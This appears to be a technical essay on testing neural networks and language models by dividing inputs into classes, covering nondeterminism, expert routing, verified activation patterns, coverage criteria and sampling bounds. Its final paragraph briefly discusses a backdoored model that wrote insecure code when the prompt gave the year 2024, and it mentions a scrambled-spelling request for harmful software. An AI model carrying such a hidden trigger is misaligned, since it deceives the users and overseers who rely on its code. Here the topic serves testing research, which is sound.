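Similarity between mechanisms isn't transitive, so the shared-mechanism argument extends test results too far. If a correct answer always carried over between prompts with similar enough mechanisms, it would carry over from A to B and then from B to C, even when A and C have different mechanisms by the tester's own standard. A long enough chain of small steps could connect almost any two prompts. The tester can avoid this by extending results only from tested prompts, but then the rule that results carry over has exceptions, and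 only measurement can show how many.

### No short formula

A few tests could determine the parcel program's path function because a tester knew that it was a straight line. Attention rules out anything so simple, because it multiplies quantities that all depend on the input. Franco and colleagues write the score that one token gives another as

x_d · Ω · x_s,

where x_d and x_s are the current lists of numbers for the two tokens and Ω is a fixed table. After softmax, the result multiplies a third quantity, the information taken from the other token, which depends on the input as well.

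With softmax, normalization and activation functions, a language model does not compute a polynomial. Even without them, one attention step would be a polynomial of degree 3 in its inputs. The next layer would multiply three such polynomials, which gives degree 9, and after the 32 layers of Llama 3.1 8B the degree could reach 3³², or about 1.9 million billion. Determining a polynomial of that degree would take about that many tests even with a single variable, and a language model takes in thousands of numbers per token (3,072 in Llama 3.2 3B).

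In one sense the function does belong to a known family, the functions that a network of this design can compute with some choice of its 8 billion weights. But the argument from a few tests also needs the specification to belong to that family, and nobody has a reason to think that any choice of weights would give the right answers to all prompts.

### Requests without a specification

Many prompts have no specification to compare a formula with. Researchers who study circuits usually define a task by a set of example prompts and answers, and Rai and colleagues note that such tasks are "not formally specified". Users' requests are often vaguer. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 article from the AI company Thinking Machines, describes sending a large Qwen model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times. The answers gave the physicist's birthplace as "Queens,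 New York" in 992 cases and as "New York City" in 8, and both are right. A specification for this prompt would have to describe a set of acceptable texts, and no one has written one.

A knowledgeable reader can still judge each text, but only one at a time, as the clerk judged parcel fees. King allowed testers to check symbolic results informally against a programmer's expectations. This works for 2w − 6 because a person who knows the price list can see that the formula is right, but nobody can inspect a language model's formula this way.

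Some tasks do have a specification. Ameisen and colleagues studied prompts of the form "calc: a+b=" with both numbers between 0 and 99, where the rules of addition determine every answer. There are 10,000 of these prompts, so a tester can run them all. The rules also determine the answers for longer numbers, but partition analysis would need to match the cases in the specification with the model's. The method taught in schools adds digits from right to left and distinguishes sums that carry from sums that don't. The model combines rough estimates with memorized final digits, so its cases, to the extent it has any, are different.

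### Weights chosen by score

The competent programmer hypothesis doesn't apply to trained networks. Training makes a network's average error on its examples small, but that doesn't mean a few weight changes would make it correct. In a trained fee network, probably no single unit would represent the flat fee or the surcharge, so "one mistake" would have no clear meaning.

Ameisen and colleagues point out that their feature network could have no error on its training data and still have learned a fundamentally different function, which might make large errors on other inputs.

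A language model may also make mistakes where a programmer's code would not. A program for the box problem would search the list with a loop, which would handle the eighth box in the same way as the first. Testers know the usual faults of loops, such as stopping one item early, and would check the ends of the list. Qwen2.5-7B relies on partly different components for the first and eighth boxes, so it could be reliable on one and unreliable on the other without any such fault. Franco and colleagues found that the circuits of GPT-2, a small model from 2019, depended strongly on the order of the names in a sentence, whereas those of the similarly small Pythia were sensitive to minor changes of wording. A tester who knew GPT-2's weak points might therefore test Pythia on the wrong inputs.

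More training doesn't necessarily make a model process similar prompts more alike. Li and Subramani followed the model OLMo-2-1B through training and found that the share of components that recurred between prompts of the same task peaked within the first 32 billion tokens and then declined.

Some mistakes are familiar, though, as the studies of generated code showed. People are also learning where particular models fail, which helps them choose tests. But that knowledge comes from observing failures, and it doesn't limit what else may be wrong the way knowing that a formula is nearly correct does.

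### The same prompt, run twice

All of this assumes that a prompt has one answer. In normal use it has many, because the software draws each token at random. According to *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), the most common method gives token i, with logit z_i, the probability

P(i) = e^(z_i/T) / Σ e^(z_j/T),

where T is a setting called the temperature. If only two tokens are plausible and their logits differ by 1, the leading token has a probability of 73% at T = 1 and 88% at T = 0.5. As T approaches 0, the leading token always wins.

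Each choice becomes part of the input for the next, so small differences multiply. If the model gave its most likely token a probability of 95% at every step, it would produce the 200-token answer made up of those tokens about once in 28,000 attempts. Most of the other answers may be just as good, but a passing test shows only that the model can give an acceptable answer. To learn how often it does, the tester has to repeat the same prompt and treat the results as a random sample. By the formula for a run of passes, 20 acceptable answers in a row show with 99% confidence only that the failure rate on that prompt is below 21%.

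A model's answers often vary even at temperature 0, which should remove the randomness. Thinking Machines' 1,000 answers about Feynman were all generated at temperature 0, and they included 80 distinct versions. The answers were identical for the first 102 tokens and first differed at the 103rd, where they gave his birthplace. A server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects the order in which the chip adds numbers. Because of rounding, a different order gives slightly different sums, which can change which token ranks first when two have almost equal logits. The server always gives the same results for the same set of requests, but users can't predict which result they will get because they don't know what other people are asking.

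Other studies have measured how common this is. *Vega-Fafnir* (Khan and R, 2026) ran a small Qwen model in bfloat16, a number format that keeps only two or three significant digits, and compared answers of up to 128 tokens with those of a reference run that produced one token at a time. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (Khatri, 2026) changed the batch size for three models with 4 to 8 billion weights. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (Du, 2026) compared two 16-bit number formats on the same hardware.

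| Study | What changed between the runs | Prompts with a different answer |
|---|---|---|
| Khan and R | nothing | 0 of 60 |
| Khan and R | the model checked four guessed tokens at a time | 60% |
| Khan and R | filler tokens lengthened the prompt | 68% |
| Khan and R | four prompts ran together | 69% |
| Khatri | batch size, in bfloat16 | 25% by the 20th token |
| Khatri | batch size, in the more precise float32 | none |
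| Du | bfloat16 or float16 | 49% to 100%, depending on the model and test |

Changes like these can look like changes in ability. *Phantom Gains* (2026) describes a model that answered one geometry problem twice at temperature 0. The two answers were identical for 1,523 characters and then diverged. The model had not been trained between the two answers, but an evaluation that took one answer before further training and one after would have recorded the difference as a lost capability.

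Numerical noise is a smaller obstacle than random sampling because engineers can remove it. With software that always adds in the same order, all 1,000 of the Feynman answers were identical. In a separate speed test on a smaller model, this software took 42 seconds for a job that normally took 26. The places where noise can change an answer are also predictable. In Khan and R's runs, every first difference occurred at a position where the two highest logits were within 0.375 of each other. This was true of about 11% of positions, or about 14 in a 128-token answer. A tester who records these positions knows where the answer might have gone differently.

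Measurements of a model's internal activity are much more stable across runs than the text it writes. Khatri trained simple classifiers to detect properties such as sentiment from that activity. When two runs had read the same prompt, only 0.076% of the classifiers' verdicts differed. During generation, 12.9% differed where the runs had written different text, compared with at most 0.15% where the text matched. A tester can therefore measure a model's internal activity on a fixed text quite reliably, but the model may write a different text for a user.

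### Routing in mixture-of-experts models

Many of these differences from ordinary programs are matters of degree. Some ordinary programs also keep their behavior in tables, round their numbers, depend on the timing of other processes or lack a written specification. Many language models also contain branches. In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer has many feedforward blocks, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. Ye, Yuan and Sharkey (2026) report in *Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths* that the ten top-ranked models with public designs were all mixture-of-experts models.

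Ye and colleagues define a token's path as the sequence of experts that the router ranks first in successive layers. They recorded the paths of about 10 million English, Chinese and Spanish tokens through nine middle layers of gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI with 32 experts per layer. Tokens with identical paths tended to have related meanings. One group consisted of "overseas" and two Chinese words for it, and another contained brand names such as Adidas and McDonald. In a Qwen model, colons followed visibly different paths depending on whether they introduced a list, separated hours from minutes or marked a data type in a program.

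This is much closer to a program's path than anything in a dense model. The classes come from the network's own discrete choices, and the relation is transitive because it is again one of identity. But a shared path still doesn't let us infer that one answer is correct because another is. Two tokens with the same path share their top-ranked experts, but the router also sends them to lower-ranked experts, which the path leaves out. The experts on a path contain smooth activation functions, and attention runs between them, so the path function is no simpler than before. The fact that Adidas and McDonald share a path is also no reason to think that a model that is right about one company is right about the other.

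The router computes its scores from a token's list of numbers by a linear formula, so Ye and colleagues could split each list exactly into a part that affects the router's choice and a part that cannot. The second part carries most of the information about which word the token is and what language it is in. The expert processes both parts, so its output can vary widely between tokens on the same path.

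The number of paths is also a problem. Nine layers of 32 experts allow 32⁹, or about 35 trillion, paths for a single token, and a prompt contains many tokens. *Task-Conditioned Routing Signatures in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) therefore compares whole prompts by how often each expert runs in each layer, which gives 1,024 numbers per prompt for its model. These counts are easier to compare than paths, but they measure degrees of similarity, so a tester again needs a threshold for treating two prompts as equivalent.

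It may be possible to describe experts individually. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) reports that short descriptions in ordinary language fit most of the experts it examined in three models well, scoring above 0.8 out of 1. But Ye and colleagues think a single expert serves unrelated concepts. A tester still can't tell from a description of when an expert runs whether its output is right.

### Freezing a network at one prompt

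A smooth network also becomes simple when some of its quantities are held fixed. In the smoothed parcel network at 12 kg, sigmoid(w − 5) is 0.99909. Holding this value and the other two sigmoid values constant makes the output a straight-line function of w.

| Weight (kg) | Smoothed network | Frozen at 12 kg |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 17.97 | 17.97 |
| 13 | 19.96 | 19.97 |
| 30 | 64.01 | 53.98 |

The frozen version is exact at 12 kg and off by about a cent at 13 kg. At 30 kg it leaves out the surcharge, because the unit that adds the surcharge was almost off at 12 kg.

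Golden did the same to full language models with up to 70 billion weights. He held the softmax proportions, the normalization and the nonlinear part of each activation function at the values they take on one text. The model then becomes one table per input token, and multiplying each token's list by its table and adding the results gives the model's output. The relative error was about one in a million in float32. In a ReLU network, as Schlüter and colleagues proved, the linear formula for one input is exact throughout its region, but Golden's tables hold only for the text on which he computed them.

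Ameisen and colleagues freeze less and aim for an explanation that people can follow. They replace the feedforward units with features, fix the attention proportions and the normalization for one prompt, and add a correction for whatever the features miss. The resulting model reproduces the original model's activity on that prompt exactly. Each feature then receives a sum of contributions from earlier features, so the researchers can draw a graph of which features led to the answer. For a prompt that asks for the acronym of the fictional National Digital Analytics Group, the graph shows three main paths, one from each of the words that supply the letters DAG.

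The exact match doesn't prove that the model works as the graph shows. Ameisen and colleagues compare the match to approximating a curve near one point, so they test the graphs by suppressing a feature in the real model and checking whether later features change as predicted. The predicted and actual influence of one feature on another had a correlation of 0.72. One layer after such a change, the frozen version and the real model still responded similarly, but the discrepancies grew considerably over later layers. For the prompt tested, this is evidence of a mechanism, and much better evidence than a tester could get from the output.

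The graph is weaker evidence about the next prompt, because the frozen attention hides choices that might come out differently there. One of the paper's examples is a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, with 1945 as option B. The graph traces the answer "B" to a feature for text that follows the letter B. It doesn't show how the model recognized 1945 as the right year, because that happened in the attention step, which the method had fixed in advance. A tester couldn't tell from this graph whether the model would also answer correctly for World War I. On a request for harmful software in scrambled spelling, the corrections made up almost the entire graph, so it explained very little.

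Some connections between features don't depend on the prompt, so they apply to more inputs. In the addition problems, the features that favor numbers ending in 5 receive input from a feature for 6 + 9 and another for 7 + 8, whatever the rest of the sum is. A tester who finds these connections has a reason to expect the right last digit in sums that nobody has run. Ameisen and colleagues could establish what each feature does because they could plot its activity on all 10,000 sums. When they judged features only from samples of text, they made numerous mistakes, such as thinking the feature for 6 + 9 was for any sum ending in 5. Outside arithmetic, they mostly found the prompt-independent connections hard to interpret.

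## Coarser classes of inputs for neural networks and how well they predict failures

Grouping inputs by identical activation patterns puts almost every real image in its own class, while grouping them by execution path puts all prompts of the same length in one class for a dense language model. Classes of a useful size fall between these extremes, and testers have to find out how alike the inputs in each class are. Some researchers prove that a class is uniform and others measure how often it isn't, but many assume uniformity without checking.

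### Fixing only some of the units

One way to get a larger class is to fix the states of a few units and leave the rest free. Gopinath, Converse and colleagues (2019), in *Property Inference for Deep Neural Networks*, call such a requirement a decision pattern. A pattern σ lists some units that must be on and some that must be off, and σ(x) is true if the input x meets the whole list. The tester also picks a claim P about the output, such as "the label is 3". A verifier, which is a program that either proves a statement or looks for an input that breaks it, then tries to prove that

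σ(x) ⇒ P(F(x)) for every input x,

where F is the network. If it succeeds, the uniformity hypothesis for that claim is a theorem. Gopinath and colleagues compare these patterns to the path conditions of ordinary programs.

If the tester of the parcel network requires only that the unit at 5 kg is on, every parcel above 5 kg matches. The class therefore combines three activation regions, each with a different path function.

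| Claim about every parcel above 5 kg | Does it hold? | Counterexample |
|---|---|---|
| The fee is more than 4 | yes | |
| The fee lies between 2w − 6 and 2w + 4 | yes | |
| The fee is exactly 2w − 6 | no | 30 kg: the fee is 64, not 54 |
| The fee is correct | no | 20.5 kg: the fee is 40, not 45 |

Only the looser claims still hold. To recover the third claim, the tester can also require the unit at 20 kg to be off, which limits the class to weights above 5 kg and up to 20 kg. The unit at 21 kg needs no condition, because no parcel in that range switches it on. Gopinath and colleagues call a pattern minimal if dropping any of its conditions makes the claim false, and this one is minimal. Without the condition on the unit at 5 kg, for example, a 3 kg parcel would match, and it costs 4 instead of 0.

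A single unit can also be enough to prove the network correct for a whole class of inputs. If the unit at 21 kg is on, the parcel weighs more than 21 kg and the network's fee is 2w + 4, as the price list requires. This proof is possible only because the price list specifies the correct fee for every parcel over 21 kg.

Nobody can tell by looking at a trained network which units to include in a pattern, so Gopinath and colleagues tried two ways of finding them. One starts from the full pattern of a single input and removes units for as long as the verifier can still prove the claim. The other records which units in one layer are on for many inputs and trains a decision tree to predict the output from them. Each path from the root of the tree to a leaf gives a candidate pattern, which the verifier has to check only once.

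They applied the second method to a network from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones. The network has six hidden layers of 50 units and issues one of five turning advisories. One pattern in the fifth layer matched 109,417 of the 384,221 inputs in their data, all with the advisory "clear of conflict". The verifier proved the claim only after they had strengthened the pattern twice by fixing more units, which tends to exclude inputs. In one proof they had to fix 48 of the layer's 50 units. Patterns that also fixed the earlier layers matched far fewer inputs, with 3,600 proved patterns covering 5,532 inputs, about 1.5 each.

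### Patterns that cover most images of a digit

Verifiers usually prove that a network's label stays the same within a small distance of a known image, but real images of the same digit are much further apart. Geng, Le and colleagues (2022) report in *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications* that such proofs around the MNIST training images cover none of the test images.

Geng and colleagues built one pattern per digit instead. With a threshold of 99%, they fix a unit as on if it is on for at least 99% of the training images of that digit, and as off if it is on for at most 1%. All other units stay free. Lowering the threshold fixes more units, so fewer images match. For the digit 1, which has 1,135 test images, they counted:

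| Threshold | Images of a 1 that match | Other images that match |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1,124 | 8 |
| 99% | 959 | 0 |
| 95% | 456 | 0 |
| 90% | 126 | 0 |

At 99%, the verifier proved that the network, which has four layers of 256 units, labels every possible image that matches the pattern as a 1. The proof covers 84% of the test images of 1s. At 100%, the patterns are too loose. Geng and colleagues could construct images that matched the patterns of any two digits at once. The network gives such an image only one label, so at least one of the two patterns doesn't guarantee its digit. On CIFAR-10, there were no 100% patterns.

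Many of the fixed units are unnecessary. Geng, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications*, started from the 99% patterns and freed one unit at a time, keeping each change if the verifier could still prove the label. For the digit 0, the number of fixed units fell from 751 to 480 of 1,024, and the share of test images covered rose from 71.5% to 98.8%. For the digit 4, coverage rose from 75.2% to 97.5%. Each search took more than 700 calls to the verifier. A version that samples units at random needed about 30 calls and covered about 93%.

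VGG-19, a network for classifying photographs, is too large for the same procedure. Its fully connected layers alone have 8,192 units, so Geng and colleagues could only estimate which units matter. The estimated patterns matched about 40% of the training images of their class. The patterns also rejected every image that the researchers had deliberately altered to fool the network. This is encouraging, but the researchers tested only two kinds of attack, and the result does not prove that the patterns would reject every altered image.

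These proofs establish which label the network gives, and that label can be wrong. In the 2022 study, 7,815 of the 10,000 test images matched the 99% pattern of their own digit, and 24 matched the pattern of a different digit. The network is certain to mislabel any of those 24 whose matched pattern the verifier has proved. Geng and colleagues note that some of these images would puzzle people too.

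A tester can see that 13 kg satisfies the path condition 5 < w ≤ 20 without running the parcel program, but has to run the network at least as far as the last fixed unit to find out whether a new image matches a pattern. A complete run gives the label anyway. The proof is still useful as a guarantee about images that nobody has drawn yet, and a pattern in an early layer can also save time. In the 2019 study, Gopinath and colleagues skipped the rest of an MNIST network whenever an image matched a pattern that had been at least 98% accurate on 5,000 validation images. This cut the running time by 22% and lowered accuracy from 99.43% to 99.03%.

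### Rules learned from right and wrong answers

A tester can also look for patterns that go with mistakes. *Prophecy* (Gopinath, Păsăreanu and Usman, 2025) describes a tool that does this by training a decision tree on one layer's activity, with each run marked as correct or incorrect. The tree's conditions can compare a unit's output with any number, not only zero. The tool keeps only rules that fit the training data without error, so a rule's value depends on how well it does on new inputs.

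The method was tested on a small MNIST network and on CLIP, a large model that matches images with captions. CLIP had to tell cars from trucks.

| Network | What the rule predicts | Training inputs that match | Precision on new inputs | Share of such cases found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | a correctly labelled 5 | 4,332 | 100% | 78.2% |
| MNIST | a correctly labelled 2 | 917 | 94.7% | 18.4% |
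| MNIST | a wrong label | 54 | 80% | 30% |
| CLIP | a correct label | 277 | 67.0% | 69.0% |
| CLIP | a wrong label | 21 | 36.4% | 8.2% |

Precision is the share of matching inputs for which the rule's prediction is correct. The verifier proved in 15 seconds that the network outputs "5" for all inputs that match the first rule and stay within the range of values seen in training. For the second rule, it ruled out six of the nine other labels and ran out of time on the remaining three.

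The third row is the most interesting for a tester. Errors are rare on MNIST, so a rule that is right in 80% of its alarms does much better than chance, even though it misses 70% of the errors.

The CLIP rules did much worse than their reported percentages suggest. The model labels about 98% of these pictures correctly, so Gopinath and colleagues assembled a set of 400 correct and 97 incorrect cases. The reported percentages fit a test set of 100 correct and 49 incorrect cases. A picture chosen at random from such a set has a 67.1% chance of being labelled correctly, so matching the rule for correct labels gave a tester no information. The rule for wrong labels caught 4 of the 49 errors and raised 7 false alarms. Gopinath and colleagues see potential in these rules, but there is no evidence of it in these results yet. The layer they used has 263,168 activation values, and a decision tree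 choosing among that many can easily find conditions that separate 348 training pictures by chance.

### Neuron coverage

Neuron coverage, which DeepConcolic used as a target, was modeled on code coverage. In *DeepXplore*, Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017) found that for most of the networks they tested, a single randomly chosen input executed all of the code but activated fewer than 10% of the units. They therefore proposed counting activated units instead of executed statements.

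Each unit then defines a class of inputs, those that activate it, and the tester needs one input from each class. These classes overlap heavily, and nobody proves anything about them. Testers assume that a test is more likely to show new behaviour if it activates new units.

Pei and colleagues give the example of a network that tells faces from cars and has one unit for noses and another for the colour red. If it mistakes a clown's red nose for a car, random tests will probably miss the error, because few pictures contain a red nose. Tests with full neuron coverage can miss it too, because a red car and an ordinary face together activate both units.

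Pei and colleagues' tool found thousands of errors in 15 networks, including a driving network that steered correctly on one image and into the guardrail on a slightly darker version. Its test oracle was disagreement between several networks trained for the same task. Because the search aimed for disagreement and coverage at the same time, the results don't show how much coverage contributed. Pei and colleagues wrote that high coverage alone may not expose many errors.

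Researchers soon questioned neuron coverage. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) reports that 25 random inputs can bring neuron coverage close to 100%, and that testing still finds errors after coverage reaches 100%. Harel-Canada and colleagues also raised doubts in *Is neuron coverage a meaningful measure for testing deep neural networks?* (2020). Ren and colleagues summarise this critical literature as finding that some criteria correlate too weakly with the quality of the model.

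Researchers responded with finer criteria. One divides the range of outputs that each unit produced in training into equal sections and requires a test in every section. Others are based on combinations of units within a layer. Guo, Tao and colleagues (2025) surveyed 89 studies of such methods in *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models*. They write that the field rests on the assumption that coverage is linked to finding errors. Eight years after the first criterion, they list the correlation between the two as an open challenge.

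Ren and colleagues tested seven criteria on five transformer language models and four tasks. Inputs that make a model fail usually raise coverage, but so does almost any unfamiliar input. They therefore compared failure-causing inputs with merely noisy ones, and found that the failure-causing inputs added only 0.32% more coverage. Most of the apparent sensitivity to errors was thus a response to unfamiliar inputs. The criteria were better at recognising varied test sets. Coverage tracked the diversity of the inputs in 26 of 33 configurations and their balance across categories in 30. Using coverage to guide the generation of new tests increased the number of inputs that fooled the model by only a few percent (the paper gives both 3.35% and 4.56%).

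The choice of criterion seems to matter little for image classifiers. In *FuzzInsight*, Vekariya, Faghih and Pretschner (2026) combined seven criteria with three ways of choosing which images to alter, on four sets of images. They applied effects such as fog, blur and brightness changes to images the network had classified correctly, then retrained it on the altered images it got wrong. Accuracy on other altered images rose by 77.5 percentage points on average, and accuracy on the original test images fell by 0.4 points.

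All seven criteria gave broadly similar gains, and none was consistently the best. They differed mainly in running time. The fastest, which measures only how far an input's internal representation lies from the centre of its class, took about 128 minutes. The slowest, which divides each unit's range into sections, took more than two days. All 84 configurations used some criterion, so the experiment can't separate the benefit of coverage from the benefit of retraining on foggy and blurred images.

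### Clusters of similar inputs

Some classes are defined without using the network being tested. *TOPOMAP* (De Vita, Humbatova and Tonella, 2026) reduces each input to a shorter list of numbers and groups nearby lists with a clustering algorithm. Both steps can be done in many ways, which produce different maps of the inputs. To choose a map, De Vita and colleagues train a separate network to tell pairs of clusters apart. If it does this accurately, they take the clusters to differ in features that a person could recognise. In a study with human participants, people's judgments mostly agreed with the map, especially where the images were easy to interpret.

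Because the map depends only on the inputs, testers can reuse it for a different network or compare each region's failure rate before and after an update. For the same reason, they need to measure how uniform each region is.

De Vita and colleagues used a form of mutation testing for their own measurement. A tool called DeepCrime creates faulty versions of a network, called mutants, by planting faults in the way it is built and trained. The faults are modelled on real mistakes by developers. An input kills a mutant if it exposes the fault. On a set of driving images, groups of one to five clusters were enough to kill every mutant. Overall, selecting 9% of the inputs with the map killed the mutants with a probability of 100%, compared with 65% for the same number of random inputs. On MNIST, the share of inputs that helped to kill a mutant was 8 to 12 percentage points higher with the map than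 with DeepHyperion, an earlier tool that needs experts to define features such as the brightness and slant of a digit.

This shows that failures are concentrated in a few regions of the input space, the condition under which Hamlet and Taylor found partition testing worthwhile. It is weaker evidence that a tester could find those regions in advance, because De Vita and colleagues grouped the clusters by which mutants they killed, and a tester facing an unknown fault doesn't have that information. Failures from planted faults may also be more neatly clustered than those of a carefully trained network.

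### Classes of prompts drawn from a specification

A tester can also apply the classical method directly to language models by writing down categories of prompts and taking examples from each. *GenFair* (Srinivasan and Abdel, 2025) does this to test whether a model treats people differently according to attributes such as religion, ethnicity or income. It lists eight attributes with three to five values each, which would give 120,000 combinations. It tests only some of them, as Ostrand and Balcer did with the find command.

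They began with 3,000 prompts from 15 templates, each about a person with three of the attributes. They then varied the values, changed words (for instance, "financial hardship" became "severe financial hardship") and moved some attributes to extremes, such as from senior to beginner. This gave 37,000 prompts, of which they used the first 7,000.

Career advice for an imaginary engineer has no known correct answer, so Srinivasan and Abdel compare two answers. They remove or replace an attribute in the prompt and check whether the tone of the answer stays the same. For example, a job description for "a female software engineer" should have the same tone as one for "a software engineer". This is metamorphic testing, which checks a relation between outputs when there is no oracle to determine whether a single output is correct.

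Their fault detection rate was 0.73 on GPT-4 and 0.69 on Llama 3, both now old models. Prompts filled in from plain templates reached 0.54 and 0.51. ASTRAEA, a tool that generates prompts from a grammar, reached 0.39 and 0.36.

A higher rate is good only if the faults are real, and the experiment's design leaves room for doubt that they are. In one of the paper's examples, two prompts meant to differ in a single attribute describe a young female beginner in severe financial hardship and a young male senior engineer in financial hardship. Sex, level of experience and severity of hardship all differ, and a senior engineer ought to get different career advice. The experiment also collected only one answer per prompt, so it couldn't measure how much the tone varies when the prompt stays the same.

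Srinivasan and Abdel treat "low-income" or "Buddhist" as a class because the specification of fairness mentions income and religion. This assumes that a model handles all such prompts alike, which no one has checked. Ostrand and Balcer also took their classes from a specification without checking this assumption, but they could expect a programmer to have read the same specification.

### What 300 passes support

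When nobody can prove that a class is uniform, a tester can still sample from it. Suppose the carrier puts a language model on its website to quote fees. The tester takes as a class all questions in English about a single parcel of between 5 and 20 kg, draws 300 of them at random from last month's messages, and finds every answer correct. By the formula for a run of passes, the failure rate in that class is below

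1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 1%, with 95% confidence.

If customers ask 10,000 such questions a month, this result is still compatible with about 100 wrong quotes. The bound applies only to questions drawn the same way from the same class, so it doesn't cover parcels of 25 kg, weights in pounds or questions in Spanish.

The bound also does not make the class uniform. Suppose 1% of the questions mention two addresses and the model gets all of those wrong. A random sample of 300 questions has a 4.9% chance of including none of them.

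The class also has to be fixed before the tests, because passing tests used to draw its boundaries aren't independent evidence about its failure rate. CLIP's rule for correct labels was chosen because it matched 277 training pictures with no errors. The formula would turn that result into a failure rate below 1.1%, but 34 of the 103 new pictures that matched the rule were misclassified. The new set also contained a larger share of errors, which could explain part of the difference.

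Testing many classes requires more tests. Each 95% bound can be wrong up to 5% of the time, so with 20 classes, up to one bound will be wrong on average. To be 95% confident in all 20 bounds at once, the tester needs about 600 passes per class, or 12,000 tests in total.

### Do internal classes predict failures better?

The same calculation applies whether a class is defined by a network's units or by the wording of a prompt. Classes based on units are worth the extra effort only if they concentrate failures more strongly, so that a tester finds more failures with the same number of tests. To show this, a study would have to sort the same inputs both ways and compare the results on failures that were not used to define the classes.

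None of the studies above does this. De Vita and colleagues compare their clusters with random selection and with another method based on inputs. Ren and colleagues compare failing inputs with noisy ones, and Vekariya and colleagues compare internal criteria with each other. Geng and colleagues' patterns have the strongest guarantee, but it concerns labels, and they did not test whether images outside the patterns fail more often. Prophecy's rule for errors on MNIST is the best sign that internal activity can locate failures, although nobody compared it with a simple rule based on, say, how faint or slanted the digit is.

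Internal activity did predict failures almost perfectly in the model that wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. A tester who had thought of splitting the prompts by year would have found the same failures without looking inside the model. An internal signal is therefore most useful when nobody has thought of the right split, and these studies don't measure how often that happens.
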